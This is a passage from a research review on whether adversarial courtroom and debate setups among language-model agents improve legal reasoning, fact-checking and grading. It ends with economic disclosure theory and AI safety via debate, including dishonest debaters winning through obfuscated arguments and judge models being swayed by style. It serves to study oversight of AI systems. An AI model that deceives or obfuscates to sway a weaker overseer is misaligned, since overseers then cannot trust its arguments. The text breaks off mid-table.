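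GPT-4o got two more questions right than the practised lawyer, effectively a tie, yet human evaluators preferred the practised lawyer in 65 to 75 per cent of their debates. The practised lawyer seems to have become better at arguing than at choosing the right response, though the sets of cases are small and the tasks differ.

Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini both wrote the questions and served as evaluator. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models get inflated scores on tests they generate themselves, partly because the style and topics suit them but mainly because the same model writes the answer key and takes the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) finds, mainly in machine translation, that this bias compounds when the same model also does the grading. The effect on AgentCourt's results is probably limited. The senior lawyers' review should have removed many bad answer keys, and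 a bias towards GPT-4o-mini would help all three versions of it on CourtBench, so it can't easily explain the gaps between them. It could, however, inflate the practised lawyer's score relative to GPT-4o's. In the debates, the evaluator was less generous than the humans in eight of the nine comparisons with the general-purpose models.

### The comparisons that nobody ran

Even if all the gains are real, their cause is unclear, because AdvEvol combines at least four ingredients: exposure to a thousand files, working through each one, writing lessons down, and an opponent. No comparison in either version removes only the opponent. Neither version includes a cooperating pair, a single agent that reads the file, reasons about it and reflects alone, or a test that switches off E_adv while keeping E_self.

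Evidence from another system suggests that an ordinary memory of past cases can produce a large improvement. In *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built legal agents that condense each finished case into a reusable entry, retrieve entries in later cases and adapt them to the new facts. The method has no step for learning from an opponent. Removing the memory lowered scores by an average of 15.2 points across five models and two legal benchmarks. Some of the benchmark tasks are trials with two sides, so opposition isn't wholly absent, and the points aren't comparable with those on CourtBench.

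The nearest thing to the missing control is a study that trained the models' weights. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (Kim, 2026) compares models trained on legal arguments with and without a live adversary, keeping everything else the same. A blinded judge preferred the competitively trained model 28 times and the other 29 times, with nine ties. This is a pilot, and AgentCourt's agents learn through notes rather than changes to their weights, so the result doesn't refute AgentCourt, but the benefit of an opponent clearly can't be taken for granted.

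### Winning the same dispute from both sides

Chen, Fan and colleagues ran the freight case twice. In the first trial, the practised lawyer represented the company that had shipped the goods and argued that purchase orders and an agency contract proved the company's relationship with the defendants. The judge agreed and ordered the defendants to pay $27,509.40 with interest, but not the travel expenses.

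In the second trial, the practised lawyer represented the defendants. It argued that the plaintiff had no evidence of any agency relationship, and that one defendant had acted on another company's instructions. The judge agreed again, finding that the contract did not explicitly include the defendants, and awarded the plaintiff nothing.

AgentCourt presents this as a sign of balanced skill, and for an advocate it is, since human lawyers also have to argue for whichever side hires them. But the pleadings were the same in both trials, and only the side the better lawyer represented changed. The defendants cannot both owe the money and not owe it, so at least one verdict was wrong on the merits.

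The judge's verdict can be defended on procedural grounds. Civil courts decide on what the parties prove, and in the printed excerpt of the second trial, the unpractised lawyer talks about travel expenses and court costs but never defends the existence of a contract. A judge who rules on the arguments made might reasonably dismiss such a claim. Even so, the verdict would not be a good basis for training the lawyers, because it would still depend on the quality of their advocacy.

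The citations in the two transcripts are more worrying. The practised agent attributes the rule that the loser pays the costs to Article 57 of the Civil Procedure Law when it represents the plaintiff, but to Article 67 when it represents the defendants. Its opponent in the second trial cites Article 67 for the burden of proof, which the practised agent places in Article 200. These citations cannot all be right. Yet the judge adopts Article 57 in the first trial and Article 200 in the second, and Chen, Fan and colleagues pick out Article 57 as an example of accurate citation. After a thousand trials, the agent still did not cite the costs rule consistently, and the only check in the courtroom was its opponent, which did not object.

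One pair of trials is weak evidence, because a judge model might reverse itself on a rerun even with the same lawyers, but a larger experiment points in the same direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, scored simulated judgments by their agreement with the real ones. In 30 cases, instructions that strengthened the plaintiff's advocacy raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, while instructions that strengthened the defendant's lowered it to 4.91. They suspect that a clearer plaintiff makes the claims and remedies more explicit for the judge.

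Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who never changes their mind is as bad as one who follows the most convincing speaker. They keep the case fixed and vary the quality of the advocates on each side, so that changes in the decision show how persuadable the judge is. They chose hard appeals on which real judges disagreed, so no answer is beyond dispute. AgentCourt's cases come with decisions by real courts, so a researcher could also test whether persuasion moved the judge towards the court's decision or away from it.

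### An experiment that would test the claim

A cooperating pair is the obvious control. To find out what the opponent contributes, the experiment needs two further conditions, one with a lone agent and one in which opposed lawyers don't study each other:

| Condition | Work on each practice case | Notes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed lawyers | Each argues an assigned side | On its own performance and the opponent's |
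| Opposed, self-reflection only | Each argues an assigned side | On its own performance |
| Cooperating lawyers | Both work out what the court should decide | On its own performance and the partner's |
| Lone agent | One agent examines both sides of the file | On its own performance |

All four would use the same model, cases and number of tokens. A lawyer in AgentCourt produces about 3,361 tokens per round of debate, so the lone agent should get as many tokens as two lawyers use, including those used to read each other's arguments. It could use them to draft the best case for each side and then criticise both.

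If the opposed lawyers reflect on a judge's decision, a fair comparison must also show the cooperating pair and the lone agent a decision on the same case. The most informative design would run every condition twice, once with the simulated verdict and once with the real court's decision. This would show whether knowing the real outcome matters more to the lawyers' learning than having an opponent.

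For the final test, with the knowledge bases frozen, the researchers should choose judgments published after the model's training data ends, so that it cannot have memorised them. To measure correctness, they would have each agent write the judgment it thinks the court should give, and evaluators would compare it with the real one. Chen, Li and colleagues provide a usable scale, which gives 35 per cent of the weight to the conclusion, 25 to the amounts of money, 20 to who is liable, and 10 each to the legal basis and the handling of several parties or claims. Lawyers should check the citations separately, since a correct outcome can be based on a legal article that does not exist.

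To test persuasiveness, every agent would argue both sides of each case against the same fixed opponent, before a judge from a different model family. Repeating some trials unchanged would show how often the judge's verdict changes by chance. The researchers could then count how many wins were for the side that won in the real court. An agent that wins more often only because it wins more weak cases has become a better advocate, which may be useful, without gaining better knowledge of the law.

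CourtBench is too small for this purpose. An unpaired test would need about 890 questions per condition, seven times as many as CourtBench has, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between 80 and 72 correct answers. A paired analysis would need fewer if the agents mostly agree. In Kim, an apparent 29 per cent advantage for competition in 18 cases became a slight disadvantage when the sample grew to 29 cases, which shows how small samples can mislead.

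Each condition should run several times from scratch, because each knowledge base depends on its particular history, and adding more questions would not fix that. An early bad lesson can shape many later ones, and Lawyers A and B came out of the same thousand trials with different scores. Five runs of each of four conditions, with 500 practice cases per run, would take about ten weeks at the speed of the 2025 system if run one after another, and much less in parallel.

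AgentCourt's claim would hold if the opposed lawyers wrote more accurate judgments than both the cooperating pair and the lone agent. If they did so only when they took notes on the opponent, the advantage would come from E_adv. If they were only more persuasive, the claim would hold for skill at winning but not for knowledge of the law. If all four groups improved equally, the improvement would come from the case files and the notes rather than from opposition.

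## Courtroom roles in legal and fact-checking tasks

AgentCourt is designed to improve its lawyer agents from one case to the next. Most systems with courtroom roles only answer the current question and retain nothing afterwards. Their designers usually compare the court with a single model or a plain debate, and attribute the difference to the courtroom format. But a court also adds searches, judges and many more model calls, any of which can raise accuracy even without opposing sides.

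### A trial for claims about COVID-19

Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching*, built PROClaim, which treats factual claims about COVID-19 as legal cases. One of them was the false claim that heart muscle damage is not an associated condition among hospitalised COVID-19 patients. The trial went like this:

1. A model split the claim into seven premises and searched abstracts of medical papers for each. It also wrote one query for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence.
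2. An arbiter model scored each abstract's relevance and credibility between 0 and 1 and multiplied the two. Abstracts above 0.5 became exhibits, 21 in all.
3. GPT-5-mini argued for the claim as the plaintiff's counsel, and DeepSeek-V3.2 argued against it for the defence. In each round, both named a gap in the evidence and the system searched again.
4. The plaintiff called a cardiologist, played by another model, who testified that autopsies had found heart damage. This helped the other side.
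5. After each round, both counsel criticised their own performance and a separate critic scored them. Debates stop when little changes any more, or after ten rounds.
6. The counsel swapped sides and debated again.
7. Three judges, each a different model, read the whole record. Two rejected the claim, which was correct. The trial had used 441,109 tokens.

The repeated searches in step 3 use a filter against duplicates. A new abstract d joins the evidence pool P only if its novelty is at least 0.20:

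novelty(d) = 1 − max cos(d, p), over all p in P

The cosine measures how close two texts are in meaning. An abstract with a similarity of 0.85 to one already in the pool has a novelty of 0.15, so the system rejects it.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the system on 120 claims from Check-COVID, a collection of claims labelled supported or refuted. They also removed one part at a time (ablation) and ran simpler systems for comparison.

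| System | Correct out of 120 | Accuracy, per cent | Pieces of evidence | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROClaim | 98 | 81.7 | 67.5 | 210,900 |
| Without repeated retrieval | 89 | 74.2 | 37.5 | 188,900 |
| Without role-switching | 93 | 77.5 | 54.0 | 147,300 |
| With one judge | 94 | 78.3 | 68.8 | 195,900 |
| Without self-reflection | 97 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 247,300 |
| Standard debate | 86 | 71.7 | 12.1 | 18,900 |
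| One call to GPT-5-mini with retrieval | 103 | 85.8 | 19.3 | – |
| One call to DeepSeek-V3.2 with retrieval | 96 | 80.0 | 18.5 | – |

### What remains for the opposing counsel

PROClaim beat standard debate by 10 points, and Chowdhury and colleagues attribute 7.5 of them to repeated retrieval. The remaining 2.5 points can't be credited to the courtroom by subtraction, because the effects of the individual parts don't add up to the total lead. The four ablations reduced the number of correct answers by 9, 5, 4 and 1, a total of 19, but the whole lead over standard debate is only 12. The parts evidently overlap. Repeated retrieval and the second debate, for example, both bring in more evidence.

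PROClaim, its ablated versions, and the standard debate all have two opposing agents and a judge. Because none of these comparisons removes the opposition, they can't show whether the adversarial roles account for much of the accuracy or none of it.

Some of the ablations also remove more than their names suggest. The version without repeated retrieval has no early stopping and a limit of three rounds per debate. Its average of exactly 6.00 rounds over two debates seems to mean that every debate ran to the limit, but Chowdhury and colleagues interpret it as longer debates on weaker evidence. Removing role-switching eliminates the entire second debate, which cuts the average number of rounds from 5.47 to 2.88 and the evidence by a fifth. The 4.2-point loss may therefore come from having less evidence and argument, rather than from the agents not switching sides.

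Opposing counsel could still improve the searches, because each has a reason to look for evidence that the other would leave out. In the heart trial, the plaintiff asked for studies comparing COVID-19 patients with other critically ill patients, while the defence asked for patient-level data to check whether earlier analyses had controlled for other causes. Both requests were sensible. But a model on neither side had already written queries for both sides in step 1, so finding counter-evidence may not require an opponent.

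Only the single-call rows have no opposition. GPT-5-mini, the plaintiff's counsel, got five more claims right on its own than the whole court did, with less than a third of the evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2, the defence counsel, got two fewer than the court. The five-claim gap is well within chance (p is about 0.38 if the answers are treated as independent samples), so the court may not be worse than GPT-5-mini alone. But there is no sign that it is more accurate, and it costs far more to run.

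Chowdhury and colleagues answer that a single call leaves no record for a person to audit, which is a fair point about transparency. They also argue that the court could do better, since at least one of its three full runs was right on 95.8 per cent of claims, but picking the right run for each claim requires knowing the answer.

Those three runs scored 95.0, 81.7 and 79.0 per cent, and the headline figure is a majority vote among them. Their plain average, 85.2 per cent, does not exceed the score of the single call to GPT-5-mini. The 16-point spread between runs of the same system is larger than any effect in the ablation table, which gives one figure per ablation and no variation between runs. PROClaim also counts a claim as supported when the panel returns "inconclusive", by analogy with the presumption of innocence. One of the three judges often abstains on true claims, and this rule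 can turn those abstentions into correct answers.

Agreement among the judges is also weak evidence of accuracy. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed repeated retrieval, the judges' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.468 to 0.599 while accuracy fell. The researchers call this an epistemic bubble, in which judges confidently converge on wrong conclusions. But agreement rose almost as much, to 0.591, when they removed self-reflection, and the number of correct answers fell by only one.

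The role-switching test is meant to show whether arguments rest on evidence. As plaintiff's counsel, GPT-5-mini described the autopsy findings as heterogeneous. After switching sides, it called autopsy studies "incontrovertible histological proof" of heart damage. The checking model still scored it 9 out of 10 for consistency, because the two arguments emphasised different aspects of the evidence. A joint score of 7 or more adds 0.10 to the court's confidence in its verdict, so an agent that argues fluently for either side can make the court more confident.

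### Critics, precedents and shortlists

*Courtroom-LLM* (Jung and Jung, 2025) uses a much simpler trial to classify short texts. GPT-4o first names the two most likely labels. Two copies of a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, then each argue for one label, and one or more judges decide. The judges also see "precedents", which are similar texts with their correct labels. In the printed example, each advocate writes a single sentence for its label without seeing the other's. Since neither rebuts the other, this is closer to double consultancy than to debate.

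The tasks include judging whether one text follows from another (RTE and ANLI), judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and choosing among six emotions. The table gives percentage accuracy with one example in the prompt. "Vote" is a majority vote among several answers, and "court" is the version in which each judge reads the previous judge's decision.

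| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o vote | GPT-4o court | Gemini alone | Gemini vote | Gemini court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 60.3 | 56.7 | 78.7 | 72.2 | 73.3 | 59.6 |
| BoolQ | 71.8 | 71.2 | 80.6 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 57.0 |
| QNLI | 72.4 | 71.0 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| ANLI | 58.2 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 56.4 |
| Emotion | 20.4 | 17.6 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 21.8 | 48.2 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the court wins on all five tasks. With Gemini-1.5-Flash, it loses to a single call on four of them, although Jung and Jung write that it beat majority voting with every model. If opposition itself produced the gains, it is hard to see why the same advocates would raise one judge's score on RTE by 18 points and lower another's by nearly 13.

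Emotion shows the largest gain, but its baseline score of 20.4 per cent is barely above the 17 per cent expected from random guessing. This is suspiciously low for GPT-4o, so part of the gain may come from repairing a bad baseline. Emotion also benefits most from the shortlist, which reduces six labels to two before the agents argue.

The precedents seem to matter as well. On BoolQ without examples, GPT-4o scored 79.4 per cent alone and 65.4 per cent in the court. Adding one example lowered the single model's score to 71.8 and raised the court's to 80.6. Both versions of the court included the arguments, so they can't explain its 15-point improvement. Jung and Jung do not test a judge that gets the shortlist and the precedents but no advocates, which would show what the arguments add.

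*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) uses courtroom roles to grade text. A grader scores a summary or a chat reply, a critic challenges the score, and a defender responds to the criticism. The grader then revises its score, and the cycle can repeat. In one example, the grader gave a summary 3 out of 5, the critic proposed 1, and the defender called this too harsh and proposed 2. The grader settled on 2, which matched the human score.

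Kumar and colleagues measure success by how well the scores rank texts in the same order as human ratings do, where 1 would be a perfect match. They ran several earlier designs on GPT-4o for comparison:

| Design | Summaries (SummEval) | Chat replies (Topical-Chat) |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Group discussion | 0.524 | 0.652 |
| Two debaters and a judge | 0.525 | 0.670 |
| Grader and critic | 0.592 | 0.685 |
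| Grader, critic and defender (CourtEval) | 0.621 | 0.736 |

Ordinary debate scores about the same as group discussion on summaries and only slightly better on chat replies. Adding a critic to a grader comes with a larger gain on summaries, and adding a defender comes with a further gain of 0.029 on summaries and 0.051 on chat replies. Among these courts, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of an opposing role. But the grader-and-critic design is a separate system with its own prompts, and Kumar and colleagues do not report results for CourtEval without its defender.

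Extra computation is another possible explanation. CourtEval takes about three times as long per cycle as a single grader, so the recommended four cycles take about twelve times as long. The average of twelve independent gradings would be a fairer comparison than a single grading. However, Kumar and colleagues report a mechanism that favours opposition. In group discussion, once an agent had given a wrong score with a convincing reason, another tended to agree with it. A critic told to challenge every score makes such agreement less likely.

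### Keeping the opposition and changing the judge or the style

Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, isolate a different courtroom role. LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and they use its questions about contracts. The "judge effect" is the difference in accuracy on the same questions between a debate with a judge and one with only the advocates:

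judge effect = accuracy with judge − accuracy with advocates only

The effect was positive in all three set-ups that used the same model for every role. Because the comparison is paired, differences in question difficulty can't favour one condition. But both conditions include opposing advocates, so the result shows only that a judge helps once two agents have argued. It doesn't show whether the judge would have done as well with two neutral analyses.

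The judge can help only if it responds to the substance of the arguments rather than their style. *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation* (Siedler, 2026) tests how much style matters in over 7,000 simulated trials of ten invented cases. Each case has a fixed summary, list of evidence and set of legal issues. The advocates' prompts give them traits such as "charismatic", "pedantic" or "quantitative". A judge running on the same model reads a summary of each side's argument and answers "guilty" or "not guilty", even in a tenant-landlord dispute.

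"Quantitative" was the highest-rated defence trait, but the defence won only 37.5 per cent of trials when using it. Siedler then trained a small model to read the case and the prosecution's traits and choose three traits for the defence. The model could also invent traits, such as "measured-skeptic". Its reward equalled the judge's confidence in a "not guilty" verdict, or the negative of that confidence for a "guilty" verdict, regardless of the evidence. The defence then won 41.1 per cent of trials, 3.6 points more than with the best fixed traits.

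Even this small gain is uncertain. The figures for the best fixed traits match those from trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the trait-choosing model trained on trials with DeepSeek-R1. The claim that varied teams win more has the same problem. Siedler compares advocates with one and two traits, but the one-trait averages are identical to those for DeepSeek-R1 and the two-trait averages to those for Gemini, so the difference could come entirely from the models.

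By comparison, chance changes many verdicts. When Siedler reran identical cases, 23 per cent of verdicts flipped after one round of argument and 8 per cent after three. More argument seems to make the judge more consistent, which is useful, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Siedler's cases have no correct verdict, so the trials can only measure persuasion.

### When the parties have to agree

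A mediator, unlike a judge, cannot impose a decision. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentMediation, a simulation based on 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The parties state their claims, a mediator proposes a solution, and the parties bargain for up to five rounds. A dispute counts as settled only if every party accepts the final solution.

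The researchers vary the parties' conflict style, using a standard classification from psychology based on how hard people push for their own interests and how much they consider those of others. They assign a style either to one randomly chosen party or to all parties. The scores for satisfaction and litigation risk, both from 0 to 100, come from disputes in which all parties have the assigned style.

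| Conflict style | Settled, one party, per cent | Settled, all parties, per cent | Satisfaction | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82 | 82 | 54.77 | 24.00 |
| Competing | 29 | 11 | 35.00 | 64.00 |
| Avoiding | 54 | 37 | 44.73 | 25.50 |
| Accommodating | 88 | 97 | 53.35 | 16.75 |
| Compromising | 95 | 99 | 58.67 | 19.25 |
| Collaborating | 93 | 99 | 61.10 | 19.00 |

A single competing party reduces the settlement rate from 82 to 29 per cent. Collaborating parties nearly always settle and have the highest satisfaction scores. These scores are weaker evidence than the settlement rates because the model's ratings agreed only modestly with those of legal experts (a kappa of 0.358), and the experts barely agreed with one another.

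This is strong evidence that a competitive style prevents settlement in the simulation, but a settlement can still be wrong. In the dispute over the café's plaster, an accommodating painter might drop his claim to the €1,500 that the café owes him. AgentMediation would record a success even though both parties had agreed on the wrong answer. The accommodating style shows signs of this problem, which Chen and colleagues call surface-level consensus. It settles more disputes than the default but leaves the parties slightly less satisfied.

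It is unknown which style leads to better solutions. Chen and colleagues assess the mediator's work by comparing its list of disputed points and relevant laws with lists by human experts, but they report these scores by model and by access to a legal database, not by conflict style. The mediator also draws up its lists before the bargaining starts, so the parties' style could influence them only through their opening statements. Parties can evidently settle without anyone having found most of the relevant law. In the default setting, 82 per cent of disputes settled, although the mediator found only 30 per cent of the legal provisions that the experts had cited. This rose to 36 per cent when the mediator looked up ten provisions.

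### Which designs can credit opposition

The tests of PROClaim and Courtroom-LLM never remove the opposing role while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show whether opposition caused any gain. CourtEval's comparison with a grader and critic suggests that a defender helps, but differences in prompts and computation could also explain the gain. Johnson and colleagues and Siedler keep opposition in every trial, so their results concern judges and advocates rather than the value of having opponents. AgentMediation varies how strongly the parties oppose each other while keeping the disputes the same. Its results can therefore show that competition causes settlements to fail, but not whether it makes the solutions better or worse.

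Some studies outside the courtroom setting have better controls. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compares two opposed advisers with a single adviser. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees an answer alone, the same answer with a critic's first objection, or a full debate with later speeches. Comparing these conditions shows how much the objection adds and how much the later speeches add. Researchers have also directly compared competitive with collaborative debate.

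A modest change to PROClaim would allow such a test. One neutral investigator could write both search queries in every round and summarise the evidence for and against the claim, using as many tokens as the two counsel. The same three judges would then decide the claim twice from the same pool of evidence, once after reading the investigator's summaries and once after reading the counsel's arguments. A second version would let the investigator and the counsel each build their own pool, to test whether opponents search better. Because PROClaim's accuracy varied by 16 points between runs, both versions would need to be run many times.

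## Theory: when opposed interests should reveal the truth

Long before language models existed, economists asked whether a decision maker learns more from two rivals or from one neutral source. In their models, the answer depends heavily on who holds which evidence and whether anyone can lie about it, details that a courtroom simulation usually leaves vague.

### Rivals who can hide documents but not forge them

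In the dispute between the café and its painter, suppose a judge who has heard nothing gives each side a 50 per cent chance of being right. Two documents matter. The manager's email favours the painter by 3 to 1, meaning that such an email is three times as likely to exist if the café owes the money as if it doesn't. The clause on extra work favours the café by 2 to 1. The judge multiplies the starting odds by the weight of each document:

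1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean a probability of 60 per cent for the painter. Agent A, who argues for the painter, would like to show the email and withhold the clause. A trusting judge who hears only A ends up at 75 per cent. But agent B then gains by producing the clause, which brings the judge back to 60 per cent. If B had shown the clause alone, the judge would be at 33 per cent and A would gain by producing the email. Whenever the judge's belief is not 60 per cent, one agent has a reason to show more.

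Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed contests in which the parties may withhold information but the decision maker can verify whatever they show. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the information comes out if, in every possible situation, some party wants the truth known. Two parties who want opposite verdicts meet this condition as long as each has all the information.

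Milgrom and Roberts only partly confirmed the conventional wisdom that competition brings out everything relevant. A well-informed and suspicious judge may not need competition. If the judge knows that the contract has a clause on extra work and A never mentions it, the judge can infer that the clause hurts A, and reaches 60 per cent confidence that A is right without B's help. A judge who is unsure whether the clause exists moves only part of the way towards that figure. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the contract has such a clause, and that it would favour one side or the other by 2 to 1. A's silence is then four fifths as likely if A is right as if A is wrong, and the judge's confidence in A ends up at about 71 per cent.

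An opponent is most useful to a judge who lacks scepticism. If the parties' interests conflict enough, competition can reduce or remove the judge's need for background knowledge and strategic sophistication. In other settings, the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

The judge could also investigate the case himself. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares this inquisitorial procedure with an adversarial one, in which the judge only hears the parties. The adversarial procedure is strictly better in his model, even if the judge is on average as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. If a painter who should have a written approval fails to produce it, the judge can count that against him, whereas the judge's own failed search reveals much less about who is right.

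### Who does the searching

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two advocates may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. In the paper's model, whoever commissions the search can't observe effort and can pay only according to the final decision.

Suppose one search could find evidence for the painter and another could find evidence for the café. Each search takes effort worth €100 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If only one search succeeds, the side it supports wins all of the disputed €1,500. If both succeed or both fail, the court splits the money equally.

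The bonus has to depend on an outright win for either side, because an investigator who did nothing would also produce a split. One search gives a 40 per cent chance of an outright win, and two searches give 48 per cent, because two successes cancel out. Since the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the bonus must be €1,250 to justify the extra €100 of effort, and the investigator can then expect to collect €600 for €200 of work. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing and no bonus would be large enough. The investigator would also be tempted to hide one document after finding both.

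Two advocates are cheaper. Each receives a bonus only if their own side wins outright, which happens 24 per cent of the time if both search, and never for an advocate who doesn't search. A bonus of €417 is then enough, because each advocate can expect to collect €100, which covers the cost of the work. The drawback is that an advocate who finds evidence for the other side will withhold it.

*Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones even when contracts can reward the information itself as well as the verdict.

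These incentives carry over most directly to models that developers train with a reward for winning. A model that has only been prompted loses nothing by searching and receives no bonus, so if PROClaim's opposing counsel search more thoroughly than a neutral model would, there must be another reason. Perhaps a model told to find support for one side keeps looking after a neutral one has settled on an answer.

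Advocates who search hard also present the most extreme evidence they find. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare an adversarial court, which bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, with an idealised neutral investigator, who averages all the evidence. They find that neither is better in every case.

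Extreme evidence is a good guide only when the extremes vary little from one sample to the next. Suppose fair quotes for the plaster repair are spread evenly between €1,000 and €2,000, and each side collects ten. The painter shows his highest, the café shows its lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. The standard error of this estimate is about €59, against €65 for the average of all twenty quotes, so the court does slightly better with the two extreme quotes. But if the quotes follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the midpoint's error doubles to about €120, while the average's stays at €65.

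### A laboratory test with people

Block, Parker and colleagues tested both procedures on human participants in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2010, first published in 2000). One party knew a decisive fact that it wanted to hide. The parties asked the questions in the adversarial version, and the judge asked them in the inquisitorial version.

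The inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often when the opponent had no idea that it existed, while the adversarial procedure did so more often when the opponent had some clue. This fits the disclosure models, because an opponent can't produce a document they lack or ask about one they have never heard of. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, separately examined how the two procedures treat cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden.

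Language-model debaters that read the same file resemble the informed opponents in this experiment. Agents that each see only part of the evidence are closer to the uninformed ones, so a system that splits its documents between rivals loses much of the benefit of opposition. But human behavior in a laboratory is an imperfect guide to models, which may disclose a damaging fact that a human litigant would hide.

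### Lies that are harder to defend than to refute

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied the adversarial idea to AI by proposing that two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than either. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a whole false story consistent while the opponent only needs to find one inconsistency.

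Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is false. The judge has no time to read them all. The honest debater says which half contains the error, then which quarter, and after ten such moves the judge has a single step to check. The judge never has to understand the whole argument, provided the honest debater knows where the error is.

The paper makes this precise with an analogy from complexity theory. With a single adviser, a judge limited to quick checks can settle problems in NP, the class of problems with short proofs that are quick to verify. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes problems that may have no short proof, such as working out who wins certain board games.

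Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw only six in total. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the evidence was again verifiable. The paper leaves open whether people are good enough judges when the argument is in words.

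### When nobody can check the claims

Without the documents, the agents can only make assertions. Agent A will say that the manager approved the work whether or not it is true, and agent B will deny it either way. A judge who understands this learns nothing and keeps their estimate at 50 per cent. A trusting judge may move towards whichever agent sounds more certain, which is worse than ignoring both.

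Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a single expert can credibly convey this way. Suppose a painter knows what a repair will cost, and the café owner knows only that any amount from €0 to €1,000 is equally likely. The painter wants the owner to expect €50 more than the truth. The owner can't believe an exact figure, because the painter would inflate it. But the painter can credibly say "low" (under €133), "middle" (€133 to €467) or "high". The categories widen towards the top, which stops him from always claiming the next one up. If he wants to exaggerate by €250 or more, no message is credible. The result is a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the truth, the listener ignores them, and neither gains by behaving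 differently.

Adding an opponent doesn't solve this if both debaters know the answer and can say anything. They can say the same things whether or not the café owes the money, and a given exchange affects the judge the same way in either case. A and B therefore face the same contest either way, and A is equally likely to win it, so the verdict is no evidence about the debt.

Imperfect checking can still help. Suppose the painter is owed the money only if the approving email exists, and A will claim that it exists whether or not it does. If the judge catches 60 per cent of invented emails and never rejects a real one, a real email is 2.5 times as likely to pass the check as an invented one, so an email that passes is evidence for A. AgentCourt, whose judge cannot look up the law, offers much weaker protection.

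In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination can lower the quality of a court's decisions if there are no suitable safeguards. In their model, both parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. Each may then test the other to convince the court that the opponent is withholding something. Debate systems that prompt each agent to attack the other's credibility may run the same risk.

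### Arguments too long to check

Even when each step can be checked, Irving and colleagues' argument relies on the honest debater being able to find the false one. In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might argue for a false conclusion in a hundred steps that each look plausible. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. If only one is wrong and the honest debater challenges a step at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the challenged step is sound and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

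The judge also can't rule for a debater just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same of an argument with a hundred sound steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

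The estimator can now give each of the hundred steps a 99 per cent chance of being true, without having to find the flaw. If the steps are independent, the conclusion then has only a 37 per cent chance of being true. To win, the prover must name a step whose estimate is wrong, but it knows no more than the estimator about where the flaw is. The paper proves that under certain conditions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, whereas in an ordinary debate it might need vastly more.

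One of those conditions is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the probability of the conclusion much. A chain of a hundred steps illustrates the method but fails this condition. Raising the estimate for each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the probability of the conclusion from 37 to 90 per cent, and no human judge could reliably tell the two estimates apart. The guarantee suits conclusions that rest on many partly independent reasons better than long chains in which every step must hold.

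### A ranking that puts competition last

Chen, Niu and colleagues use cheap talk to rank competitive, consensus-seeking and collaborative debate. In the November 2026 version of their paper, an ideal judge starts with the agents' initial reasons and answers and then adds the weight of their messages on a logarithmic scale. For the invoice, the email contributes log 3 and the clause contributes −log 2. The total is log 1.5, which corresponds to the same 60 per cent as before. R₀ is the judge's error rate without debate.

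The agents reach an equilibrium when neither can gain by changing only its own messages. A debate can have several, and the definitions do not treat them alike:

| Debate | What each agent maximises | Equilibrium in the definition |
|---|---|---|
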